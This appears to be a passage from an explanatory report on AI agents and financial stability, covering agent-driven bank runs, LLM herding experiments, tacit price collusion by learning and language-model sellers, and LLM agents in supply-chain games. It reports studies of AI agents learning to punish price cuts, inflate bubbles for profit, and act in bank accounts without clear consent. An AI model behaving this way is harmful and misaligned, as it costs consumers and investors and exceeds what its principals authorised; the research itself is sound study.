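Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there too.

The damage to other firms was limited. Prices of some stocks jumped or fell by more than 10%, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six of them. But most of the market traded normally, and many of Knight's losses were other traders' gains. When Knight's program pushed prices out of line, other traders traded against it and pushed prices back, so the feedback was stabilising. A group of investors put $400 million into Knight within days, and a rival, Getco, merged with it the following year.

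In 2010, by contrast, no large firm collapsed, but the market stopped working for several minutes because sellers could not count on anything close to a fair price. The Flash Crash was therefore a brief systemic failure, while Knight's loss was a failure of one firm. The distinction is not always this clear. Knight ended the morning with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, and if it had been unable to sell them or raise money, the firms it had traded with might have lost money too.

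Mistakes like Knight's could become more common. Adrian (2026), speaking at a European Central Bank forum, expects generative AI to speed up the coding and testing of trading strategies, so that firms can deploy and withdraw them sooner. Faster testing might catch more faults like Knight's, but firms might also install new code far more often, with less time to check that every server has it.

### Could AI agents cause a bank run?

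Banks are vulnerable to the same kind of feedback as markets. A bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone at once, so customers who see others withdrawing their money have a reason to do the same. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed how AI might affect this process in a speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). Customers now have to make transfers themselves, but an AI agent could move their money as soon as it noticed a better interest rate or a sign of trouble, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes" (quoted in Charles, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, 2026). Barr feared that banks would have no time to raise cash and regulators would have no time to intervene.

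#### What happened at Silicon Valley Bank

The obvious comparison is Silicon Valley Bank, and Barr led the Federal Reserve's review of its collapse. On the evening of 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed it on 10 March. In September 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, had withdrawn about $17 billion over about ten days.

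People made the decisions in 2023. Many of the bank's customers were technology start-ups that shared the same investors, and they warned one another by phone, message and social media. They had good reason to hurry because more than 90% of the deposits were above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance. The episode partly supports Barr because it shows that well-connected customers with online banking can already empty a bank faster than regulators had planned for. Agents would therefore be speeding up a process that is already very fast.

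The payment system partly determines how much agents could speed up a bank run. To lose $42 billion in ten minutes, a bank would have to pay out about 60 times as fast as it would over a ten-hour day. Many ordinary transfers between American banks settle in batches, and banks limit how much a customer can send online. But slow payments might not save a bank. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank before most of that $100 billion had left because the bank could not pay, and agents could build up a queue of withdrawal requests that large while the staff were asleep.

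#### What banks have seen so far

Barr also said that major banks, which he did not name, had found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts but could not verify whether the customers had agreed. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an October Axios story based on unnamed sources, had described what may be the same incidents. In most of them, a customer had willingly given an assistant a username and password, which breaks most banks' rules. In others, agents phoned call centres or seemed to do things the customer had not requested.

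Many banks can't tell whether an agent has a customer's permission or has gone rogue. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled with this. Two industry leaders said at a banking conference in June that banks did not build their fraud and identity checks for software that acts as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). Morgan Stanley has started to block outside agents, according to Mills's sources, but a spokesperson said it had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Both statements could be true if the bank is blocking assistants that customers had authorized.

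Charles reports that agents have already made more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, so software can pay for things on a large scale without a person at the keyboard. But the number of transactions does not measure how much money moved, and very small payments for online services would not threaten a bank.

#### What is still conjecture

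None of these accounts describes agents draining a bank, or even moving deposits in large numbers. Experts consulted for *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) pointed to technical hurdles and to the inertia of depositors, most of whom leave their money where it is. The inertia argument holds for now but may not last. A customer who would never compare interest rates every week might set up an agent once to do it, and the customer's inertia would then no longer protect the bank.

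Barr's scenario requires large numbers of customers to have agents and banks to let those agents move money, which the biggest American banks currently refuse to do. The agents must also respond to the same signal at about the same time, and experiments on AI herding have begun to test whether they would.

Other people in finance are worried about AI, but mostly for different reasons. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey of its market contacts, 87% called AI a salient risk to the financial system. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists three fears from that survey: cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI projects and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint. The 87% figure is therefore poor evidence that the industry expects agent-driven runs.

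Barr's speech also combined two kinds of withdrawal that would affect banks differently. Agents that look for signs of trouble would matter mainly for customers above the insurance limit, the group that fled in 2023. Agents that look for the best interest rate, which worried Torsten Slok of Apollo, would also move insured household savings, even out of a healthy bank. Banks count on those savings to stay put and lend against them for years. They could lose the savings gradually, without a panic, and have to pay more to get them back. A panic would require agents to treat other customers' withdrawals as a warning, so that each withdrawal set off more. Nobody knows how strongly the assistants now on sale would react to such a warning.

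## Do AI traders and sellers herd or collude?

AI agents could cause the bank run that Barr described only if they herd, meaning that they all act alike at once. They can herd by copying one another or by reasoning alike from the same information. In most experiments so far, language models copy the crowd less than people do, but they might still all react alike to the same news. Agents may also collude, learning to keep prices or profits high without being told to. The evidence for collusion is stronger than the evidence for herding, at least in simulated markets.

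### An experiment on following the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, using language models instead of the original 32 London finance professionals. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing with an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint, either white, which suggests 100, or blue, which suggests 0. The hint is right 70% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier trades, and the price moves in response to them. Before seeing their hint, traders state what they would do for each colour, which shows whether the hint affects their choice.

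In one version of the market, traders should always follow their own hint. The price starts at 50. A first purchase suggests a white hint and raises the price to 70, and a second raises it to about 84. A third trader with a blue hint should value the asset at 70, because the blue hint cancels one of the two white ones. That is below the price, so the trader should follow the hint and sell. The models' decisions were to buy on white and sell on blue in 61% of cases, compared with 46% for the professionals.

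In the other version, traders can profit from copying others. The pricing rule is based on an 85% chance that there is no news about the asset, so the price moves slowly, but the traders know there is news. After two purchases the price is only about 58, and even a trader with a blue hint should value the asset at about 69 and buy. The professionals followed their hints in 51% of decisions and the models in 97%. The models never herded, although herding was the better choice in more than a third of cases.

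Across both versions, the models made the same trade regardless of the hint in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

The models resisted herding largely because of a mistake. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, they valued the asset at 70 or 30 based on the hint alone, ignoring what the earlier trades revealed. Both values are below 84, so a trader who reasons this way will sell at that price whatever the hint, which explains the trades against the crowd.

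Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding would be profitable. In the slow-price market, the models now copied the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Herding was the better choice in 82% of decisions, probably because each copied trade made the crowd look larger to the next trader. Firms will tune their trading agents for profit, so these models may be a better guide to real trading than the ones that never herded. However, real firms do not know in advance when copying will be profitable.

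The models were also sensitive to labels. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, they did the opposite of what the hint implied in a quarter of all decisions. Those errors came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. Both models are now old, and current ones may not have this weakness. But the test shows how a flaw in one model could lead every firm that uses it to make the same mistake.

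Other experiments give more mixed results. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used a market design known to produce bubbles and crashes among human traders. Language models varied less in their strategies than people and did not reliably produce large bubbles. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) describes a more realistic simulated stock market, with an order book, dividends and agents that have different instructions. The models kept to their assigned roles, such as value investor or trend follower, and the market produced both bubbles and sensible prices. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market of language-model traders will form a bubble.

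Lopez-Lira's result suggests that the instructions matter at least as much as the model. If an agent reliably follows trends when its owner tells it to, a market's stability depends on how many owners give that instruction. Similar prompts at many firms could produce similar trades, even if the agents ignore each other.

### Why central bankers still worry

Central bankers mostly fear that agents will reason alike, but Hansen and Lee did not set out to test this. In their experiment, each trader received a separate hint, so traders who followed their hints often made opposite trades. In a real market, hundreds of funds read the same headline at once. Models that follow their information 97% of the time would then nearly all make the same trade, so the behavior that counts as not herding in the experiment could produce herding in a real market.

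In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagined a neural network that trades on its estimate of what assets are worth. In his scenario, investors move their money to whatever performs best, so human traders gradually leave the market and firms settle on similar models. The market becomes more efficient on ordinary days but less able to absorb a shock. Hall compared this with the hedge fund LTCM, whose Nobel prize-winning founders inspired many imitators before the fund almost collapsed in 1998.

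Hall also imagined a program that profits from predicting other traders' orders. Such a program might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and so make a shock worse. It could behave well for years and show this tendency only in a crisis.

Hall presented all this as a thought experiment about future systems. He said it was his "intuition" that their behaviour would become more similar, but thought AI might make markets more diverse at first. A year later he told British MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

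The Bank has since paid more attention to the problem. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament in April 2026 that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June she warned that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could increase volatility at times of stress, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Such agents would raise *k* in the feedback formula, because a 1% fall would set off more selling.

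In November the Bank of England published another speech by Hall, *Principals and Agents*. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Seung Jung Lee, who co-wrote the herding study, also co-wrote *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), which argues that when many firms depend on the same AI infrastructure, a single fault becomes a shock to all of them.

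Project Logos should provide better evidence. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched it in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will build a simulated market in which language-model agents manage investment portfolios alongside managers that follow simple rules. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will study how the agents interpret information, divide up their money and respond to constraints over time. According to a BIS summary of the project, they also want to find out what makes the agents act alike, whether this amplifies a shock, and which interventions change it.

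This is closer to the real worry than a game with separate hints. But the planned comparison is with rule-based programs. It could show that language models behave more alike than those programs do, but not that they behave more alike than the human fund managers they might replace, who also read the same news and copy each other.

### How a program learns to punish price cuts

Tacit collusion means prices or trades that work as a cartel's would, without any agreement or communication. Suppose two sellers, A and B, each choose a high or a low price every morning, and earn these invented daily profits:

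| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges the high price** | A £100, B £100 | A £20, B £150 |
| **A charges the low price** | A £150, B £20 | A £60, B £60 |

On any single day, a seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does. Sellers who consider only that day's profit therefore earn £60 each, although they could earn £100 each if both charged the high price.

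Programs that learn by trial and error can reach the £100 without any agreement. In a Q-learning program's table of scores, the situation here is the prices that both sellers charged recently. After each day the program moves the score for the price it chose some way towards

today's profit + *δ* × (the best score available tomorrow)

where *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Take *δ* = 0.9.

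At first both programs try prices more or less at random. Suppose A cuts its price and B does not. B earns £20 if it keeps its price high and £60 if it cuts too, so as its program tries both, its score for cutting in that situation rises. B then tends to match A's price cuts, although nobody programmed it to punish them. A cut now brings A high earnings for one day and low earnings for several days after, so A's score for cutting falls.

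If both sellers stay at the high price, each one's score settles at 100/(1 − 0.9) = £1,000. If A cuts its price and two days of low prices follow before both return to the high price, A's score for the cut is

150 + (0.9 × 60) + (0.9² × 60) + (0.9³ × 1,000) ≈ £982

so the cut doesn't pay. After only one day of low prices the figure would be £1,014, and it would. Collusion therefore depends on a punishment that is long enough and a program that gives enough weight to the future. Faster repricing helps to sustain it, because a rival that responds within minutes leaves the price-cutter little time to profit.

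This outcome isn't guaranteed. If B always charges the low price, A's best response is to do the same, and two programs could settle there. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by having pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market, with 15 possible prices and no way to communicate. On average, profits rose about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the level of a perfect cartel. In the example above, that would be £94 a day for each seller.

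High prices alone do not prove that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, since they might simply not have learned that undercutting is profitable. So the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price too, and both then returned to the old price over the next several rounds.

### Language models as sellers

The programs in that experiment took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or about 19 months at one price a minute. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), critics argued that such programs were slow to train and that competitors could exploit them. Language models largely avoid the training problem because they are already trained.

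Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested AI sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Each seller was a copy of GPT-4 that received recent prices and sales, along with its own notes from earlier rounds. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within 300 rounds, pairs of sellers were charging well above the competitive price.

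Small changes in the prompt's wording had a large effect on prices. One prompt told the agents not to undermine profitability. Another encouraged them to experiment and reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but under the first, prices were higher and the agents more often noted concerns about price wars. A shopkeeper could easily write either prompt without intending collusion, so intent is a poor test for regulators to use.

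Sellers can also collude without coordinating prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes simulated firms, run by language models, that chose how much of several goods to sell. The models divided the market, with each firm concentrating on different goods. A regulator that looked only for matching prices could miss this.

### Trading programs that learn to hold back

In financial markets, collusion takes the form of cautious trading. Suppose several speculators learn that a share is worth more than its price. If they all buy heavily, the price jumps and little profit remains. Each earns more if they all buy slowly, but each is tempted to buy faster than the others.

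Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs and found that the programs earned more than they would have under competition, without agreeing or communicating. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes two ways this happened. In one, which occurs when there is little random trading, the programs learn a price trigger, where a large price move shows that one of them has traded too aggressively and the others respond by trading aggressively too. The threat of this response discourages each program from trading aggressively in the first place, much as the price war does in the two-seller example.

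When there is a lot of random trading, prices are too noisy to reveal which program traded more aggressively than the others, but the programs still become too cautious. They try an aggressive trade, lose money through bad luck, rate that strategy poorly and seldom try it again. Because they all become cautious, they all earn more. The economists call this route "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of noise, neither mechanism works well, and the programs behave more competitively.

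Either route harms other investors, because prices reflect less of what the speculators know and it becomes harder to trade without moving the price. These effects make the market work less well, but they don't amount to a crash.

The same group's later study is more relevant to systemic risk. Its programs can plan, meaning they anticipate how a trade today will change tomorrow's market. The simulated market also contains trend followers, who buy because the price has risen. After good news, the planning programs buy together and push the price above what the asset is worth. Trend followers then buy, and the programs sell to them before the price falls back. According to Goldstein, simpler Q-learning programs do not trade this way.

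This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each program has a reason to sell before the others do. If no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a program that defects. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, reports that the programs still found strategies that overcame both obstacles, and that the effect appeared when trend following was strong. The programs therefore did the most damage in a market that already had a lot of feedback. The result also somewhat supports Hall's conjecture that a program could learn to profit from instability, although it comes from a simulation rather than a real market.

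### Petrol prices and rents

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change its prices much more often. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, they estimate that adoption raised margins by about 9% on average at stations with local competitors, but they find no such rise at stations with no competitor nearby.

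In areas with two stations, margins rose only when both stations adopted the software. An early version of the study put the increase at 28%, and it began only about a year after adoption. Better judgment of demand alone should also have raised margins for a single adopter or a local monopolist. The delay also fits programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other. But the economists inferred adoption from prices and could not inspect the software, so they could not observe a punishment strategy directly.

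In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that the company collected confidential data from competing landlords and used it to recommend rents to all of them. This mechanism is different because no program had to learn by trial and error; the landlords allegedly shared their information and used the same software for advice. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

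In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement. Under its terms, the software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and any confidential data used to train RealPage's models must be at least 12 months old. The company must also change features that discouraged rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. It did not admit liability. New York went further that autumn by passing a law against software that coordinates rents between landlords.

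Neither the settlement nor the New York law makes high prices illegal in themselves. American competition law mainly punishes agreements, so two sellers whose separate programs learn to avoid price cuts have probably broken no law. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. Sharing such data is therefore much legally riskier than using a program that happens to collude.

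### Are laboratory markets too simple?

The objection that AI sellers learn too slowly to collude in practice is now much weaker. Language models reached high prices in 300 rounds, and owners could train even a slow learner in a simulator before using it. The objection that laboratory markets are too simple is harder to answer. Most experiments have a few sellers using identical programs, stable demand, and no new entrants to undercut them.

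More sellers make collusion harder. Calvano and colleagues found that profits rose 85% of the way to the cartel level with two programs, 64% with three and 56% with four. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Jussi Keppo and colleagues, reports that collusion between language models also weakens when they differ in patience or have access to different data. These results suggest that tacit collusion is most likely in a small local market where the sellers have all bought similar software, which is also where the German study found it.

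Goldstein replies that AI agents do not know whether they are in a laboratory, so experiments on them should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people. This answers only part of the objection, because a Q-learning program follows the same procedure anywhere, but what it learns depends on the market around it, and the simulated market is a simplification.

Researchers also disagree about why profits are high. Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov argue in *Collusion by Mistake* that programs can earn too much because they stop experimenting too soon. If so, a firm with a better program could undercut the rest and take their customers, which might correct the problem. The firm would gain much less if its rivals had learned to punish price cuts. The forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' experiment and the price triggers in the trading study both provide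 evidence of such punishment, whereas "artificial stupidity" is a mistake that a cleverer competitor might exploit.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He argues that it means a secret agreement, and the trading study expressly says there was none. He has a point about blame, because it is hard to accuse a firm of conspiracy without a secret agreement. But a tenant or a pension fund pays the same high price whatever the reason for it. The disagreement matters mostly for what regulators should do, since the law usually relies on evidence of messages and intent, which may not exist when programs set the prices.

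### When buying agents take the first offer

Customers might use their own agents to compare every seller, which could make undercutting profitable again. Microsoft researchers tested such agents in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where AI agents act for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants and building contractors, received offers and chose one. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, and the researchers estimated that a fast reply had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one.

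This bias shifts competition among sellers from price towards speed. If a restaurant that replies in one second at £22 beats another that replies in three seconds at £18, the slower restaurant gains more from a faster server than from a lower price. Sellers also benefit from being contacted first, so a platform could charge them for early contact. The models tested date from 2025 and newer ones may compare offers more carefully, so the size of the bias matters less than the fact that all the tested models had it.

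Such a bias could also keep prices high even if sellers don't punish each other's price cuts. In the two-seller example, A earns £150 from a price cut only because customers notice and switch. If their agents take whichever offer comes first, the cut wins few new customers and A earns less on each sale. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that if looking at a second offer takes even a little time or money, every seller can end up charging the monopoly price. Software removes almost all of that time and expense, but customers benefit only if their agents compare the offers.

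## What happens when agents place supply chain orders?

Agents that place orders can destabilise a supply chain even if they neither collude nor copy one another. When a firm orders more, its supplier has to guess whether customers are buying more or the firm is only refilling its shelves. If the supplier guesses wrong, it passes the error on to the next supplier in its own order. This causes the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from shops back to factories. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name after noticing that shoppers bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate while wholesalers' orders for them varied widely.

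### The beer game

Business schools teach the effect with the beer game, a simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player ships what the stage below has ordered, then decides how much to order from the stage above. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk. A case of beer typically costs $0.50 for each week it sits in stock and $1 for each week a customer waits for it. The team tries to keep the total cost low.

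In the standard version of the beer game, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This one change is enough to make orders swing widely. The retailer runs short and orders extra to rebuild its stock. The delivery takes weeks, so the retailer orders extra again, and the wholesaler, who sees only the orders, concludes that demand has soared. Eventually all the beer arrives and orders collapse. John Sterman of MIT analysed such games in 1989 and estimated that players took account of only about a third of the goods they had ordered but not yet received.

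Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang showed in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) that sensible managers can cause the effect too. Firms raise their forecasts when orders rise. They order in batches to save on transport, so a supplier might receive no orders for three weeks and then one for a full truckload. When goods are scarce, suppliers often divide them in proportion to orders, which encourages buyers to order more than they need. Promotions lead customers to buy several weeks' worth at once. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later removed all four causes from the game, and the swings shrank but did not disappear, partly because players still overlooked goods they had ordered but not yet received.

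The effect is less common in real industries than in classrooms. In 2007, Gérard Cachon, Taylor Randall and Glen Schmidt found it in American data for most wholesale industries, but not for most retail or manufacturing industries, where firms often smooth out seasonal peaks.

### How much each stage adds

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much forecasting alone must add to the variability of orders. Suppose a shop's program forecasts daily sales as the average of sales over the last *p* days. An order takes *L* days to arrive (the lead time), so each evening the program orders enough to bring the shop's stock, including goods on the way, up to *L* days of forecast sales.

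Now customers buy one extra case. The program orders one case to replace it. The average has also risen by 1/*p*, which raises the target by *L*/*p*, so the program orders that much more as well. When that day drops out of the average, the target falls again and the program orders *L*/*p* less. Each order is therefore (1 + *L*/*p*) times the latest day's sales, minus *L*/*p* times the sales of the day that has just dropped out. If sales on different days are independent, the variance of orders (the average squared distance from their mean) divided by the variance of sales is

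(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

This is a lower bound, because programs usually add a safety margin that also moves with recent sales. If the program at each stage uses only the orders from the stage below, the factors multiply. With a lead time of two days and a ten-day average, the factor is 1.48 per stage, or 1.48⁴ ≈ 4.8 over four stages. The factory's orders then have almost five times the variance of shop sales, so a typical swing is about 2.2 times as large.

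The group's book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*, also gives a formula for a chain in which every stage sees the shop's sales. It is the earlier formula with *L* replaced by the sum of all the stages' lead times.

| Lead time *L* | Days averaged *p* | Factor for one stage | Four stages, each seeing only orders | Four stages, all seeing shop sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.48 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
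| 2 | 5 | 2.12 | 20 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.22 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Agents can therefore calm a chain by shortening *L*, for example by handling paperwork in a minute instead of a day, or destabilise it by shortening *p*, for example by reacting to the last few days' sales. Only the ratio *L*/*p* matters, so halving both leaves the swings unchanged. Sharing sales data helps most where the swings are worst, but it never removes them. Keeping the target fixed would remove them, since each order would then equal the day's sales, but the shop would not adapt when demand changed.

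The formula assumes that firms can return surplus goods free of charge, and it omits shortages and panic buying, which managers often fear most.

### Language models in the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared their results with those of more than 100 students from 12 Georgia Tech classes, who had played under the same conditions. Older models had roughly double the students' costs. Among newer models with no special preparation, GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33% and Qwen-3 4B, a very small model, by 77%. Better prompts, shared data and a spending cap brought the best reduction to 80%, compared with 67% in the group's earlier article, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025).

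The agents beat students in large part because people play the beer game badly. Earlier research found that experienced managers do about as badly as students. Simple ordering rules are a harder test. In *InvAgent* (Quan and Liu, 2024), GPT-4 agents ran a four-stage chain under five patterns of demand. They came first under one pattern, but in the other four they lost to programs trained by trial and error, and in two of those they also lost to a simple rule. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), newer models also did worse than a simple rule. In normal conditions, their chains cost between 4% and 77% more than a chain that always ordered up to a fixed target.

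#### The same game, different results

Costs also varied widely between runs of the same model. Long and colleagues had each model play the same 25-week game 30 times. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644, more than the student teams' average. Across three models, the standard deviation ranged from 26% to 52% of the average cost.

The retailer's orders varied little between runs, but the variation grew over the weeks and at each stage closer to the factory. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents caused it. Taking the most common answer from 100 attempts at each order did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models have no stable ordering policy, rather than a good one with random errors.

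*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found even larger differences with three small models in a similar game. In one pair of games with identical customers, the variance of the last supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in one game and 134 times in the other. All three models amplified swings in demand, largely by batching orders. Two of them ordered nothing in 39–60% of decisions and then bought in bulk, although the game gave no bulk discount. The exact ratios are unreliable because each game lasted only 12 rounds and a textbook rule also produced large swings.

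Technical faults caused some of the zero orders in Amar's first games. When a model failed to answer, for instance because it had hit a usage limit, the game recorded an order of zero. Amar later counted these failures separately, but a real supplier might not be able to tell a customer whose software is down from one who needs no stock.

People can order even more erratically than agents. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek and GPT agents in a game where everyone knew the range of demand, and compared them with people in two earlier studies. The agents also produced a bullwhip effect. The median variance of their orders was between 12 and 23, depending on the model, which was only somewhat below the human medians of 20 and 31. The mean variance differed far more, at 29–58 for the agents and more than 1,100 and 8,400 for the two human groups,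 which means a few people placed enormous orders. The agents' main advantage in this game was that they avoided such extreme mistakes.

#### Sharing data and training together

When Long and colleagues showed every agent the current week's customer sales, costs fell by 7–38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it helped an older model but made the newer ones do worse than with current sales alone. Sharing stock levels made every team's orders steadier in Jiang and colleagues' game, but Long and colleagues found that it often made the bullwhip effect worse. A firm would therefore have to test whether sharing stock levels helps its own agents.

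Agents can also agree on orders in advance. In *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), agents at neighbouring firms bargained over each order for up to three rounds. Bargaining reduced a measure of the bullwhip effect by 33% with a smaller model and 66% with a larger one, compared with agents that only shared information and a calculated target. The researchers used settings that made the models answer almost identically each time, so the results provide little evidence about reliability. They still wanted a person to check the agents' decisions.

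Training made the largest difference. Long and colleagues trained a single version of Qwen-3 4B on the pooled experience of all four stages. The average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of the worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When they instead trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Real supply chains look more like the second arrangement, because firms keep their costs confidential and each has reason to tune its agent for its own benefit.

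A spending cap doesn't require such cooperation. When Long and colleagues limited what each untrained Qwen agent could spend over the game, average costs fell by 22% and the cost of the worst run fell by 45%. Someone still has to choose the limit, and a limit tight enough to stop panic buying could also stop an agent from meeting a real surge in demand.

### When a storm warning arrives

The supermarket system that tripled its order after a storm closed a port had no warning of the closure. Joo and colleagues tested what language-model agents do when they are warned. In their simulated chain, an overseas factory ships goods through a port to an importer, who supplies a wholesaler, who supplies a retailer. On day 11 all four companies learn that there is a 50% chance of a typhoon closing the port on day 17. On day 15 an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. If the port closes,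 it stays shut for three days and then takes almost two weeks to clear the queue.

In normal weather, all four models tested ordered more steadily than customers bought, so there was no bullwhip effect. Amar's small models had done much worse, though in a different game. But after the warning, GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as a simple rule that covers the expected shortage. GPT-6.1 Terra ordered about as much as the rule.

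Much of the extra stock went to the wrong place. Only the importer receives goods through the port, but in the three chains that overreacted, the wholesalers and retailers stocked up too. Their orders can use up the importer's stock just before its deliveries stop. In the Sonnet chain, when the update pointed towards the port and the port then closed, the importer's backlog was three times as large as it would have been without a warning.

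The warning raised costs for the Opus and Sonnet chains under all ten patterns of customer demand. For the other two chains, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. No model's chain gained from the warning on average, even when the port did close, but a simple rule that added a little stock only at the importer gained slightly.

This resembles the exaggerated orders that Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang described, except that a forecast alone set it off, without any rationing. It also supports the central bankers' worry about agents that receive the same news, since one public warning prompted four companies to buy at once. However, a single model played all four companies in each chain, with little time to reason and only one wording of the instructions. Joo and colleagues did not test people with the same warnings, so the experiment cannot show whether human buyers would have panicked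 less.

### Ordering software in real companies

Ordering software has caused costly failures since at least 2001. In February of that year, Nike said that problems with new demand-planning software from i2 Technologies had cost it about $100 million in sales. The software had led Nike to order too many of some shoes and too few of others. i2 blamed the way Nike had installed the software.

Cisco, which makes network equipment, wrote down about $2.2 billion of inventory the same year. During the internet boom, customers who feared shortages had ordered the same equipment from several suppliers, intending to keep whichever arrived first. Cisco's forecasting software counted the duplicates as real demand, and the company committed to buying parts months ahead. When the boom ended, the duplicate orders disappeared. Cisco's managers had also been too optimistic about demand, so the software was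 only part of the cause.

Neither failure was systemic, because shoppers could still buy trainers and the losses fell mostly on the companies and their investors. A supply chain comes closer to systemic failure when firms cannot place or receive orders at all.

### Maersk and UNFI without their computers

Two cyberattacks show how heavily the movement of goods depends on software. Both hit ordinary business systems and neither was a failure of AI agents, so they are not evidence of how well agents make decisions.

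On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, which handled almost a fifth of the world's container trade. It had spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it wiped tens of thousands of Maersk's computers. Western governments later blamed the Russian military, whose target was Ukraine. Maersk's ships could still sail, but 17 of its 76 port terminals had trouble working because staff no longer knew what was in the containers or where each one should go. Lorries queued outside closed gates, and customers could not book online.

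Maersk staff took bookings through private email accounts, WhatsApp and spreadsheets, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 article in *Wired*. Maersk also needed luck, because the malware had destroyed all but one copy of the data that controlled access to its network. The surviving copy was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

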